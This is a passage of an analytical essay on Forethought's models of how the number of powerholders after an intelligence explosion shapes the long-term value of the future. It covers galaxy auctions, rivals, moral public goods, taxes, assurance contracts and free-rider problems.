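| 1 | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 43% | 23% |
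| 100,000 | almost zero | 50% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | almost zero | 50% | almost zero |

While N is small, expected value is roughly N × p, because each new powerholder is another chance to get a bodhisattva, who would usually have no rival. Expected value levels off once at least one bodhisattva or rival is almost certain to be present. If p is 1 in 10,000, for example, one would expect ten of each among 100,000 powerholders. An extra bodhisattva would raise the bodhisattvas' share and an extra rival would lower it, and on average the two effects cancel out. Adding more powerholders then makes the result more predictable but leaves the average share at 50%. The share typically falls within about 11 percentage points of one half when N is 100,000, and within about 4 points when N is a million. Forethought's guesses for p range from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million, so the N at which expected value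 levels off is very uncertain.

The chance of a near-best future behaves differently, because with these values of p and q it requires at least one bodhisattva and, in practice, no rivals. The probability is about (1 − e^(−Np)) × e^(−Nq), which peaks at 25% with around 7,000 powerholders and then falls towards zero. With a million powerholders, bodhisattvas and rivals almost always split the universe fairly evenly. This is no loss on a linear view, but someone trying to maximise the chance of a near-best future, rather than expected value, would want far fewer powerholders than someone who wanted to be sure of reaching the plateau.

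Under a linear view, expected value without trade is p for every N, but trade raises it to p/(p + q) when N is large. This is an increase by a factor of 1/(p + q), or 5,000 when p and q are both 1 in 10,000. The gain comes entirely from resources that easygoers give up. If there were no easygoers, p + q would equal 1, so trade would add nothing and N would again make no difference to expected value.

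The low values at small N depend on a less obvious assumption, that only powerholders can acquire distant galaxies. An easygoing dictator who has the Milky Way and no plans for anything else might, if he were even slightly generous, give a few billion other galaxies to a subject with the right values who asked for them. A world with one powerholder could then do almost as well as a world with many. Forethought raises doubts about a similar possibility when it discusses how people refine their values. Those without power might depend on a ruler's goodwill and hesitate to push for unusual views, or he might not take them seriously. These worries are reasonable, but they are about how rulers treat petitioners, which isn't part of the model.

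### Would easygoers stay easily satisfied?

The model holds only if most powerholders remain as uninterested in distant galaxies as most people seem to be today. But after an intelligence explosion, they might be millions or billions of times richer than anyone is now, and that wealth could change what they spend money on.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers an argument that people would give away a larger share of their money if they became much richer. Most people have both selfish and altruistic preferences, and returns to selfish spending usually diminish faster. As an invented example, suppose a woman gets 1,000,000 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending $x on herself and y units from spending $y on others. An extra dollar spent on herself gives her 1,000,000/x units, while an extra dollar spent on others always gives her 1. She therefore spends her first million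 dollars on herself and everything beyond that on others. With $100,000 she gives nothing away, with $2 million she gives away half, and with $1 trillion she gives away 99.9999%. On this argument, even someone with a weak preference for doing good would spend nearly all their money on it if they became rich enough.

Forethought accepts part of this. If people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, it expects most resources to go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. But those preferences may not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, ever more copies of herself, galaxies for their own sake, or more galaxy-sized art installations than a competitor has. Ideological preferences can also be insatiable, and a person who sincerely wants to do good may be wrong about what is good. In the invented example, y could equally represent spending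 on shrines.

The evidence on whether people become more altruistic as they get richer is weak but not encouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Their giving would be a larger share of their spending, since they reinvest much of their income. Billionaires also own very little compared with the resources available in space, and some may plan to give more later. Still, if wealth easily made people more altruistic, we might expect a clearer shift among people whose fortunes are thousands of times larger than most.

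The abundance argument also poses a problem for the auction. If growing wealth turns people towards preferences that never run out, it turns easygoers into bodhisattvas or rivals. Suppose that p and q both start at 1 in 10,000, and that easygoers who make up 10% of all powerholders then develop linear preferences. If 1% of these converts have the right values, bodhisattvas become 0.11% of all powerholders, while bodhisattvas and rivals together make up 10.02%. The plateau falls from 50% to about 1.1%. If 60% of the converts have the right values, it rises to 60% instead. In both cases the plateau depends almost entirely on the share of converts with the right values, rather than on the original estimates of p and q, and abundance alone gives no reason to expect that share to be high.

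Forethought thinks that people who reflect on their values with the help of superintelligent advisers may become much more likely to adopt linear views. New technology might also let individuals benefit from huge amounts of resources. MacAskill lists the spread of linear preferences among the main challenges to his hope that moral trade will lead to a near-best future.

The timing of the deal could therefore matter a lot. People who still want only local things might happily sell their distant claims, but they might refuse once their local wants were met. An early auction would suit buyers with large ambitions, but it would also hold easygoers to bargains they might later regret and give would-be bodhisattvas little time to work out what was worth building. A rival who moved early would benefit just as much from the low prices.

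### Would distant space stay cheap?

An auction also requires property rights that people respect and a market that everyone can enter, and neither exists in space today. In a podcast of 10 November 2026, Forethought's Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former researcher there, discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space. Those shut out might fight back, for example by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites. Forethought had published an article on 30 October about whether a first mover could shut everyone else out.

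If one government or company controlled access to space, the initial shares in the model would no longer be equal. That actor could keep distant galaxies for itself or charge bodhisattvas as much as they could pay. An easygoing gatekeeper might still sell cheaply, but an ambitious one would have no reason to sell. A million people could then hold equal shares of Earth's wealth while a single powerholder effectively decided what happened beyond Earth.

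Bargaining could raise the price even with open access. A single bodhisattva gets the galaxies at a low price because thousands of easygoers compete to sell. If the easygoers negotiated together, they could demand much more, perhaps including a say in what she builds. Ord notes that much of the potential gain from a moral trade may be lost, depending on how the parties negotiate. Easygoers would still have little reason to block a deal, since they have hardly any use for the galaxies themselves.

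### What if rivals are common?

The model's encouraging results also depend on rivals being rare. In the next table, p stays at 1 in 10,000 and q varies. The last column gives the number of powerholders needed to reach 90% of the plateau.

| Rate of rivals (q) | Expected value at the plateau | N needed for 90% of the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | about 21,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | about 11,500 |
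| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | about 2,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | about 230 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 22 |

When rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, expected value levels off once there are roughly 1/q powerholders, where q is the share who are rivals. The first person to want the distant galaxies is then almost always a rival, and any bodhisattva who appears later has to outbid many others. If a tenth of powerholders are rivals, expected value levels off at 0.1%, and going from 22 powerholders to billions adds almost nothing. Forethought therefore says that a few highly motivated bodhisattvas no longer bring much value if more than 10% of powerholders are rivals. This holds only while bodhisattvas are rare. If they also made up a tenth of powerholders, they would get half the universe on average, and a few dozen powerholders would be enough.

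*The value of moral diversity* treats it as plausible that rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas, because both must care about distant places and about using vast resources. *Convergence and Compromise* is less favourable. Forethought suggests there that if one person in 1,000 had altruistic preferences when the bargaining took place, such people would make up about one in 100 of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind. That implies one person in ten has linear preferences (1/1,000 divided by 1/100), so the rate of rivals is close to 10%. If p is 1 in 10,000, this puts the world in the last row of the table. Forethought calls this a rough guess, and nobody has measured either rate, but the difference between the two essays is enough to move expected value from 50% to 0.1%.

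MacAskill's estimate lies between these extremes. He and Moorhouse report that he once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it might be, and that these arguments raised his estimate to 5–10%. If that estimate rested only on the auction model, it would imply 9 to 19 rivals for each bodhisattva, since 1/(1 + 9) is 10% and 1/(1 + 19) is 5%. But it presumably also allows for trade breaking down or never starting, so the ratio it implies may be lower.

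Hybrid goods could make rivals less of a problem. Suppose that bodhisattvas hold 1% of distant resources and rivals hold 99%, and that some hybrid use gives each side 90% as much value as its favourite use. The bodhisattvas could hand over their 1% on condition that a tenth of all the resources went to the hybrid. The rivals would get 90% plus 0.9 × 10%, or 99%, the same as without a deal. The bodhisattvas would get 9% instead of 1%, and any better deal for them would leave the rivals worse off. If the hybrid gave each side less than half as much value as its favourite use, the bodhisattvas would do better to keep their 1%.

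Forethought doubts that linear views will often have such good hybrids, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific. Views that seem similar may not combine any better. For example, two people who value worship but pray to different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship can serve both gods at once.

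## When would many actors pay for goods that they all value a little?

If a tenth or more of powerholders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas can no longer buy much of the universe. But in the auction model, each rival wants only one thing, while most people want several. Someone who most wants a galaxy full of copies of herself might also slightly prefer that other galaxies contain happy civilisations. If enough powerholders share a weak preference like this, they may all gain by pooling resources to satisfy it.

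Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. The value of each option to her is proportional to the resources used, but a galaxy of her own simulations is worth a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and other people's simulations are worth almost nothing. Acting alone, everyone chooses simulations. If they all agree to put their galaxies into the shared good, each person gives up a galaxy of simulations worth 1 to her and gets a million galaxies of the shared good worth 0.001 each, or 1,000 in total.

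The simulations are an idiosyncratic good, which only the person paying for them values. The civilisations are a moral public good, which many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays. People value an ordinary public good, such as street lighting, because it benefits them personally. Forethought's examples of moral public goods include poverty relief, animal welfare, art and science. It acknowledges that the two kinds of public good overlap, since people may want to prevent a catastrophe both to save themselves and for the sake of future generations. Most of the benefit would be moral in galaxies that their owners will never visit.

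Each owner would do slightly better still if the other 999,999 gave up their galaxies and she kept hers, since 999.999 + 1 is a little more than 1,000. This is the free-rider problem, and it can prevent a deal that they would all welcome.

### From poverty relief to galaxies

The earliest version of the argument that Forethought knows of is about poverty. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman wrote that poverty distressed him, and that he benefited from its relief whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did", but give less without that assurance. He thought that social pressure could provide the assurance in small communities, but much less easily in large, impersonal ones. Friedman was a famous critic of big government and considered private charity in many ways the best remedy, yet he accepted this argument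 as a reason for the state to put a floor under everyone's standard of living. He saw no way to decide the height of the floor except by the taxes that most people were willing to impose on themselves. Other economists developed the idea, including Hochman and Rodgers in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969), which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* cites.

The term "moral public good" comes from *Moral public goods* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. Each person's welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he values giving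 a peasant a dollar only a hundredth as much as keeping it. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble and gives it to the peasants, each noble loses one dollar but the peasants gain a thousand, which he values ten times as much as the dollar he lost.

The gain shrinks as the peasants grow richer and disappears when the two classes have about equal total incomes. If people kept earning the same amounts, the best tax for the nobles would be about 45%, shared equally among everyone. A noble's income would fall to 55% of its old level and a peasant's would rise 5.5-fold, so the noble's satisfaction would change by ln 0.55 + ln 5.5, or about +1.1. At 90%, the rate in Christiano's example, the change is only about +0.01, so the nobles would hardly prefer it to no tax. Christiano thinks the argument supports redistribution of roughly 30% to 70%, not complete equality.

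The example also shows that people can support a tax even when they care far too little to give privately. A noble would have to care about peasants 100 times as much as he does before he gave anything away by himself, but he would still welcome a small tax if he cared almost ten times less than he does. These two levels of concern differ by a factor of 1,000, the number of nobles. Christiano was replying to the libertarian economist David Friedman, who had argued that if nearly everyone wants to feed the hungry, some kind person will do it without the state.

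### How many powerholders does a deal need?

Forethought's linear model has a simple threshold. Let a person's satisfaction be u = x + m × g, where x is spending on her idiosyncratic good, g is everyone's total spending on the shared good, and m is the value to her of a unit of the shared good relative to a unit of her own. If she moves one unit to the shared good alone, she loses 1 and gains m, which is a bad bargain whenever m is below 1. If N people each move one unit, each of them loses 1 and gains N × m. A deal can therefore benefit everyone only if

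N × m ≥ 1,

or equivalently if N is at least 1/m. (At exactly 1, they break even.) In the galaxy example m is 0.001, so a thousand owners would be just enough and a million get a thousandfold gain.

Because both goods have linear value, people spend nothing on the shared good below the threshold and everything on it above. Once a thousand people coordinate, a fairly selfish population (m = 0.001) spends as much on it as a very generous one (m = 0.5). Forethought concludes that how strongly people care about shared goods may matter less than what those goods are. Bostrom and colleagues made a similar point about farm animals, where great wealth made any concern above zero enough, but here the multiplier is the number of people who pay together.

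Hybrid goods cannot match this. Two people with different linear values, each owning a galaxy, can at best double their satisfaction by finding a use for both galaxies that each considers nearly ideal. A hundredfold gain would require a use that 100 people with different values all considered nearly ideal. With a moral public good, additional partners produce more of the same thing.

A deal is useful only if people share some values but not all of them. If their values converged completely, they would fund the same thing without a deal, and if they had no values in common, no deal would be possible. Not everyone has to value the good, because any group of S people who do can pool their resources to fund it if S × m is at least 1. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought notes that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but doubts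 that this means their moral views will converge. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree about them may still want to use a galaxy very differently.

The threshold also assumes equal shares. If someone who owns a fraction s of all resources joins a deal in which everyone gives everything, she loses s and gains m, so she benefits only if m is greater than s. In the earlier case of 1,000 powerholders, one of whom held 90% of everything, the largest owner would refuse unless he valued the shared good at least 90% as much as his own projects. The other 999 could still pool their tenth of the resources if m was above about 0.001, but the shared good would then receive only 10% of all resources.

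Nobody knows what m would be. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought guesses that it lies between one in a million and 1, with each factor of ten equally likely. On that guess, the chance that N powerholders can make a deal is log₁₀(N)/6, or 17% for ten powerholders, 50% for a thousand and 100% for a million. Forethought gives two reasons for the lower limit. A person may be unable to tell an extremely weak preference from none, and people who care so little about one shared good could probably find a better deal over another. But in *Moral public goods are a big deal*, it also calls ratios of a few billion to one "somewhat plausible". The chance reaches 100% at a million powerholders only because the lower limit is one in a million. If m could be as low as one in a billion, the chance would be log₁₀(N)/9, which is 67% for a million powerholders.

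### One ruler, many owners and many coordinated owners

A richer version of the model adds ordinary needs. Forethought assumes $100 trillion of wealth, 10 billion people and three goods that each cost $1 a unit: basics such as food and housing, self-simulations, and a good that everyone values. A person who spends $x on basics and $y on simulations, in a world that spends $g on the shared good, has satisfaction

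u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

An actor gets diminishing returns from spending on basics. Her returns from simulations and the shared good are linear, but she values a dollar of simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good. In the coordinated case, an arrangement such as a tax makes everyone pay for the shared good together.

| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Self-simulations | Shared good |
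|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Everything else | $0 |
| 10 billion uncoordinated owners | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion coordinated owners | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The ruler buys basics until another dollar of them adds less value than a dollar of simulations, which adds 0.025. After he has spent $x on basics, the next dollar adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 at $400. He spends the rest on simulations, because a dollar of the shared good never adds more than 5 × 10⁻¹². Uncoordinated owners with $10,000 each make the same choice, spending $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations. If they coordinate, each dollar that everyone gives up produces $10 billion of the shared good, which is worth 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to each person. That is twice what a dollar of simulations adds, and more than another dollar of basics adds once a person has spent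 $100 on them. Each person therefore spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

Everyone prefers the coordinated result, which gives each person a satisfaction of 10 + 495 = 505, compared with 20 + 240 = 260 without coordination. Satisfaction less than doubles, whereas the gain in the galaxy example is a thousandfold, because 10 billion people are only twice the 5 billion needed. A billion coordinated owners would spend nothing on the shared good, since a dollar from each of them would be worth only 0.005 to each owner. The jump from $0 to $99 trillion therefore depends on the chosen weights, and Forethought presents the figures only as an illustration.

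One ruler and billions of owners who don't coordinate get the same result here. Spreading power makes it worthwhile for the owners to agree to pay for these goods together, but it only changes the result if they can make that agreement.

### What if returns diminish?

Spreading power can even reduce shared spending if people don't coordinate. Suppose each person's satisfaction is u = √x + k√g, where x is private spending, g is shared spending, and k is the weight on the shared good. Both kinds of spending then have diminishing returns. The results below follow from the equations in Forethought's appendix, which covers a general family of such functions.

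A person divides her money so that the last unit spent on either good brings the same satisfaction. That unit brings 1/(2√x) when spent privately and k/(2√g) when spent on the shared good. For one ruler, setting these equal gives a ratio of shared to private spending of g/x = k². Among N uncoordinated owners, each compares the shared total with her own private spending, which is 1/N of all private spending, so the ratio falls to k²/N. With coordination, each unit she gives up adds N units to the shared good, so the return on it rises to Nk/(2√g) and the ratio becomes k²N.

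For k = 0.1, the shared good receives the following portion of all resources.

| N | Uncoordinated | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one ruler) | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | 99.99% |

A ruler can satisfy his private wants so fully that more private spending adds little, so he has more reason to fund a shared good. A hundred owners have a hundred sets of private wants and less to spend on each. Coordination multiplies what each of them gets from giving, and if value rises with the square root of spending, this more than makes up for the larger number of private wants. Without coordination, each additional owner reduces total spending on the shared good.

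Forethought finds the same order whenever satisfaction from each good rises with spending raised to a power between 0 and 1. If satisfaction from private spending is linear and only the shared good has diminishing returns, many uncoordinated owners together spend as much on the shared good as a single ruler would. Coordinated owners spend at least that much.

A ruler can outspend even a coordinated group if private wants stop abruptly. Let each person want exactly one unit of resources for private use and get nothing from a second, so that u = min(1, x) + kg, with k between 0 and 1. Out of total resources B, a ruler keeps 1 unit and spends B − 1 on the shared good. If N × k is below 1, each of N owners prefers to keep her first unit even when everyone coordinates, so they spend B − N. (If N × k is above 1, coordinated owners give up even that unit and spend all of B.)

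The ruler's advantage is N − 1 units, which is small if resources far exceed N. With a million units and a thousand owners, he puts 999,999 into the shared good and they put in 999,000, which is about 0.1% less. Coordination adds nothing when N × k is below 1, since owners who have what they want give the rest to the shared good anyway. The difference is large only if satisfying private wants takes up much of the available resources. If eight billion people each wanted one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, they would keep 40% of them, while a ruler would keep one. If each person wanted only a star system, the Milky Way would have more than enough.

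Some people may give a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods, regardless of what those resources could achieve. Forethought thinks many people behave like this today. If everyone gives 10%, then 10% of all resources goes to shared goods whether one person or a billion people hold power, and coordination changes nothing. Forethought shows that this behaviour could arise if a person's selfish and moral sides bargained over her budget.

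That result depends on whether each powerholder cares about how much she gives to the shared good or about the total given. In Forethought's version she cares about her own giving, so the shared good is, as Forethought admits, really another idiosyncratic good. Suppose instead that she cares about the total, with u = ln(x) + (1/9)ln(g), where x is her private spending and g is everyone's combined spending on the shared good. One ruler would still spend 10% on the shared good, and so would any number of coordinated owners. But a hundred uncoordinated owners would spend only about 0.1%, because each would rely on the others (the ratio of shared to private spending falls from 1/9 to 1/900). The number of powerholders therefore matters only if they care about the total and can't coordinate.

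In another variant, the value of spending is linear for a person's moral side and logarithmic for their selfish side. Richer people then give away a larger fraction. If the split maximises the product of the two sides' gains, someone with 1,000 units gives about 84% and someone with a million gives about 92%. Dividing the million units among a thousand people would lower spending on shared goods slightly.

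In the cases Forethought checked, coordination never reduced shared spending, but spreading power sometimes did. Forethought is unsure how general this is, because future people might have some common type of preference that it missed.

The strongest results for a large N require linear preferences. The earlier argument from abundance is one reason to expect them, and Forethought adds another from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Given some standard technical assumptions, only views that are linear in population size make the value of doing good here independent of how much good exists in distant galaxies or existed in the distant past. Sales like those in the auction of distant galaxies could also leave most resources with people with linear preferences.

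But those sales would leave fewer possible partners. If 10,000 people begin with equal power and 9,000 of them sell their distant claims, only 1,000 remain to decide what happens far away. A deal among the buyers then requires m to be at least 1/1,000 instead of 1/10,000.

### Which goods would people fund?

Many goods fall between copies of oneself and a good that everyone values, such as societies that share one's nationality, religion or ideology. People may coordinate on one of these. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of spending on herself at 1, on her nation at 0.01 and on a good that everyone values at 0.0001. There are 10 billion people, of whom 1 billion belong to her nation and share her preferences. If the nation pools its resources, each unit she gives is worth 1 billion × 0.01, or 10 million, to her. If the whole world pools its resources, each unit is worth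 10 billion × 0.0001, or 1 million. She therefore chooses to pool with her nation. If the other 9 billion people belong to nine similar nations, no one funds the good that everyone values.

In general, members of a group would choose a good that everyone shares over their group's own good only if the shared good's value to them, as a fraction of the group good's value, exceeds the group's share of all powerholders. The nationalist's group is a tenth of the world, so she would have to value the universal good more than a tenth as much as her nation's good, and she values it only a hundredth as much. If the world instead consisted of 200 equal nations, her nation's pool would be worth only 500,000 to her, less than the universal good, so she would choose the universal good.

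Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues in a footnote that adding powerholders can itself lead people to abandon the wider deal, but its example doesn't support this. It imagines ten people from ten different nations who value copies of themselves at 1, national glory at 0.8 and hedonium, or matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at 0.11. If all ten fund hedonium, each gets 10 × 0.11, or 1.1, which is more than the 1 they would get from copies of themselves. The footnote claims that twenty people, two from each nation, would instead pair up to fund national glory. But each would get 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, from glory and 20 × 0.11, or 2.2, from hedonium. Doubling every nation doubles the value of both options, so people would still choose hedonium. If one nation had three of the twenty people, they would each get 2.4 from glory and would prefer to leave. Smaller deals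 can therefore undermine the wider one, but this depends on a group's share of the population, not on population size.

This matters when power goes to the citizens of one country. A billion powerholders from a single nation might easily meet the condition N × m ≥ 1, but they could also pool their resources for national glory, and they would choose the universal good only if they valued it more than that. If the billion came from ten equal nations, they would choose the universal good if they valued it at least a tenth as much as their own nation's glory. The same applies to a junta whose members share an ideology.

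People may also agree to fund something worthless or cruel, when private spending might have done at least a little good. Forethought's examples are leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves, which it assumes would have no value, and punishing wrongdoers excessively, which would have negative value. The threshold works the same way for harmful goods as for beneficial ones, so a thousand people who each faintly want harsh punishment could jointly pay for what none of them would fund alone. Forethought doubts that such cases would dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That offers some protection against pooled spending on things that others hate, but much less against spending on pointless things, which nobody has a reason to stop.

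Forethought is more hopeful if there is an objectively best use of resources, because many people might then give that use at least a little weight. But people might especially value minds like their own, so a deal among humans could fill space with happy human societies even though other kinds of mind would have got more joy or freedom from the same resources. On the linear view used to judge the future, that could lose most of the achievable value, even though everyone in the deal was pleased with the result.

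Pooling also makes the outcome an all-or-nothing bet. If everyone funds one good, and that good has probability c of being right by the standard used to judge the future, expected value is c, whatever the shape of V. In the benchmark, where a very large number of powerholders acted separately and a tenth of them had the right values, they achieved 0.10 under linear value and 0.32 under V = √s. If c were 0.2, pooling would double expected value under linear value and reduce it by more than a third under V = √s. But if people acting separately would spend everything on copies of themselves, and those copies were worth nothing by the same standard, they would achieve zero. A deal with even a small chance of funding the right good would then be an improvement.

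## Could many actors coordinate, and would the distribution last?

Even when powerholders would all gain if everyone contributed to a shared good, each has a reason to leave it to the others. Each of the million galaxy owners would do slightly better by keeping her simulations while the rest contributed, and nobody will contribute if everyone acts on that reason.

Providers of some public goods avoid this problem by charging users. Forethought gives the example of lighthouses, which harbour fees may once have funded, since only ships that came into port and paid got the full benefit. But nobody can charge for the existence of happy civilisations in a distant galaxy this way, because once they exist, everyone who wanted them to exist gets what they wanted, whether or not they paid. The money has to come from taxes, social pressure or voluntary contracts.

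### Taxes and social norms

A tax solves the problem by making payment compulsory. But people who lose the vote pay for goods they don't value, and the shared goods they do value may get no funding. Suppose 400,000 people in a population of a million value each unit spent on some good a thousandth as much as a unit spent on themselves. If they each contributed one unit, each would get 400 units' worth of satisfaction in return, but they could lose every vote on funding it.

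A tax also has to reach enough people. In the earlier example, each of 10 billion people valued private simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good. If the world were divided into two equal states, each state's citizens would just break even by taxing themselves to fund it. With three equal states, none would fund the good without a treaty, and states would have the same reasons to free-ride as individuals do. Forethought therefore favours one government, or a fairly small number, over millions of independent territories.

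Social norms can lead people to contribute to a shared good without a state, because people want to win praise, avoid disapproval or live up to their idea of themselves. Forethought doubts that such pressure works well in communities larger than hundreds or thousands of people. A thousand contributors are enough only if each values the shared good at least a thousandth as much as private spending. Forethought finds it quite plausible that people will value private spending a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, in which case a thousand contributors would be too few. Norms can also attach to arbitrary goals, and norms that demand too much or punish too harshly are hard to renegotiate.

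### Contracts that take effect if enough people sign

Even when agreements are reliable and easy to negotiate, actors can be tempted to let others sign and benefit without joining. Forethought at first expected voluntary deals to be easy because superintelligent AI would simplify negotiation and make promises credible.

An assurance contract commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If it requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, and signing is safe because nobody pays if the contract fails. But a single refusal is enough to stop it, and someone might refuse out of stubbornness or because the designer misjudged their preferences. If each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing, a contract among 1,000 people succeeds 37% of the time, and one among 10,000 people succeeds 0.005% of the time.

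A lower threshold makes the contract less fragile but brings back free-riding. In Forethought's model, N people decide simultaneously whether to sign. If at least a fraction q of them do, each signatory pays $1 and the shared good receives $qN, with any money above that amount wasted. Each person values a dollar of the shared good at m, so a successful contract gives each person a benefit of mqN, whether or not they signed.

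A signature matters in two situations. If exactly qN − 1 others sign, hers completes the contract and she gains mqN − 1. If qN or more others sign, the contract succeeds anyway and she loses 1. She is indifferent between signing and not signing when

Pr(X = qN − 1) × (mqN − 1) = Pr(X ≥ qN),

where X is the number of other people who sign. Forethought looks for the probability of signing that makes this equation true when everyone uses it.

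Suppose N is 1,000, m is 0.01 and q is 90%. A successful contract is worth $9 to each person, so completing it brings a net gain of $8. The equation holds when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%. The chance that exactly 899 of the other 999 people sign is then about 3.6%, and the chance that at least 900 do is about 29%, eight times as high. The contract takes effect only about a third of the time, although everyone would gain ninefold from it.

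The next table applies the equation to other values of m, still with a 90% threshold. (The figures are calculations that use a normal approximation for large groups.)

| Value of the shared good (m) | People needed for signatories to gain | People needed for a 50% chance of success | People needed for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 110 | 1,800 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 | 175,000 | 3 million |
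| 1 in 10,000 | 11,000 | 17.5 million | 300 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 110,000 | 1.75 billion | 30 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 million | 175 billion | 3 trillion |

The contract usually fails for any population between the second and third columns, and that range widens quickly as m falls. When m is one in 100,000, the contract almost always fails, even for 100 million people who would each get $900 of benefit for $1. Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%, and the equation gives about 0.1%. If m were one in 1,000, the contract would succeed 99% of the time for the same population.

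Larger groups do better for a given m because the benefit of success grows in proportion to N, while the chance that one person's signature is decisive shrinks only with the square root of N. But a large population can still fund far less through contracts than through taxes. For an even chance of success, a contract needs N to be about 0.17/m², whereas a tax can benefit everyone once N reaches 1/m. A million people relying on this contract could therefore fund roughly the same goods as 2,400 taxpayers.

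The model may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that nobody knows who else will sign. If a mediator chose 90% of the population by lottery and asked only them, each signature would be decisive and none of the chosen would gain by refusing. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that such efficient outcomes can be stable when a public good is all-or-nothing. But if people expected the mediator to replace anyone who refused, they would again gain by refusing. If the mediator replaced nobody, one mistake would stop the contract.

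A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a small sum if it fails. Under a unanimity rule, this gives people a stronger reason to sign, but a single refusal still makes the contract fail. Under a 90% rule, it does little to stop people from holding out in the hope that others will pay, since they receive the sum only if the good goes unfunded. The payments must also be small compared with expected contributions, or whoever finances them could buy the good directly. With 100 million people and an initial 0.1% chance of success, expected payments equal to a tenth of expected contributions would raise that chance to about 0.35%.

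Quadratic funding encourages giving by adding a match that grows with the number of donors. In its standard form, the total funding equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations. If a thousand people give $1 each, the public good they fund receives $1 million, of which $999,000 is the match. Forethought doesn't see who would supply the match without a government that taxes people.

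### Can any voluntary scheme work?

An impossibility result suggests that the problem isn't specific to these contracts. *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods* (Saijo and Yamato, 2009) studies schemes that people can decline to join while still benefiting from whatever the participants pay for.

In one of their examples, two people have 3 and 4 units of wealth. The first person's satisfaction is her private spending plus 2 ln(y), where y is the amount of the public good, and the second's is private spending plus 3 ln(y). An efficient scheme that charges people according to how much they value the good would collect 2 units from the first and 3 from the second. The first person's satisfaction would then be 1 + 2 ln 5, or about 4.2. If she stays out, the second still contributes 3, and her satisfaction is 3 + 2 ln 3, or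 about 5.2. If the first joins, the second also does better by staying out, with a satisfaction of about 6.1 instead of 5.8.

For preferences of this form, Saijo and Yamato prove that at least one person always gains by leaving such a scheme, whatever its size. For another common family of preferences, the person who would contribute least leaves if her weight on private spending exceeds 50% in a group of two, about 3% in a group of ten or about 0.01% in a group of a thousand. They extend the result to a wide class of schemes in which a new member never raises the total paid by existing ones. Larger groups do worse here, unlike in the assurance contract, partly because returns to the public good diminish and one person's absence makes little difference.

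The result assumes that people know each other's preferences, and it covers only some one-shot schemes. It also excludes the strictly linear preferences in Forethought's model, although leaving is just as tempting with those if the others keep paying, since a person who leaves saves 1 and loses only m. Saijo and Yamato add that cooperation has emerged in experiments through spiteful behaviour, which their theory doesn't predict. The result also doesn't apply if a scheme's designer can cancel the public good unless everyone joins. But the designer would then have to stop those who did join from funding it themselves, which requires something close to a government's power.

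Voluntary schemes may still achieve something. In *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, Furusawa and Konishi (2010) find that a group of contributors can form and remain stable while others free-ride, though the group usually provides less of the public good than is efficient. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already contributed, but thinks some of these might work.

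Advanced technology could add a new way to avoid paying for shared goods. Suppose a designer can read everyone's preferences and offers each person a deal she would accept to help fund a shared good. Someone who expects this could alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about the good. The designer would leave her out, and the others would still provide what she used to want. If everyone did the same, nobody would be left to fund it. The designer could promise in advance to include anyone who had ever cared about the good, but people hoping to escape could try to commit themselves first. A general tax avoids most of this problem because what a person owes doesn't depend on what she values.

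### Cooperation without contact

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, would remove free-riding without any enforcement. The idea goes back to Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* and starts from the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If the other player reasons almost exactly as you do, your decision to cooperate is strong evidence that she will cooperate too. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, so it recommends cooperating.

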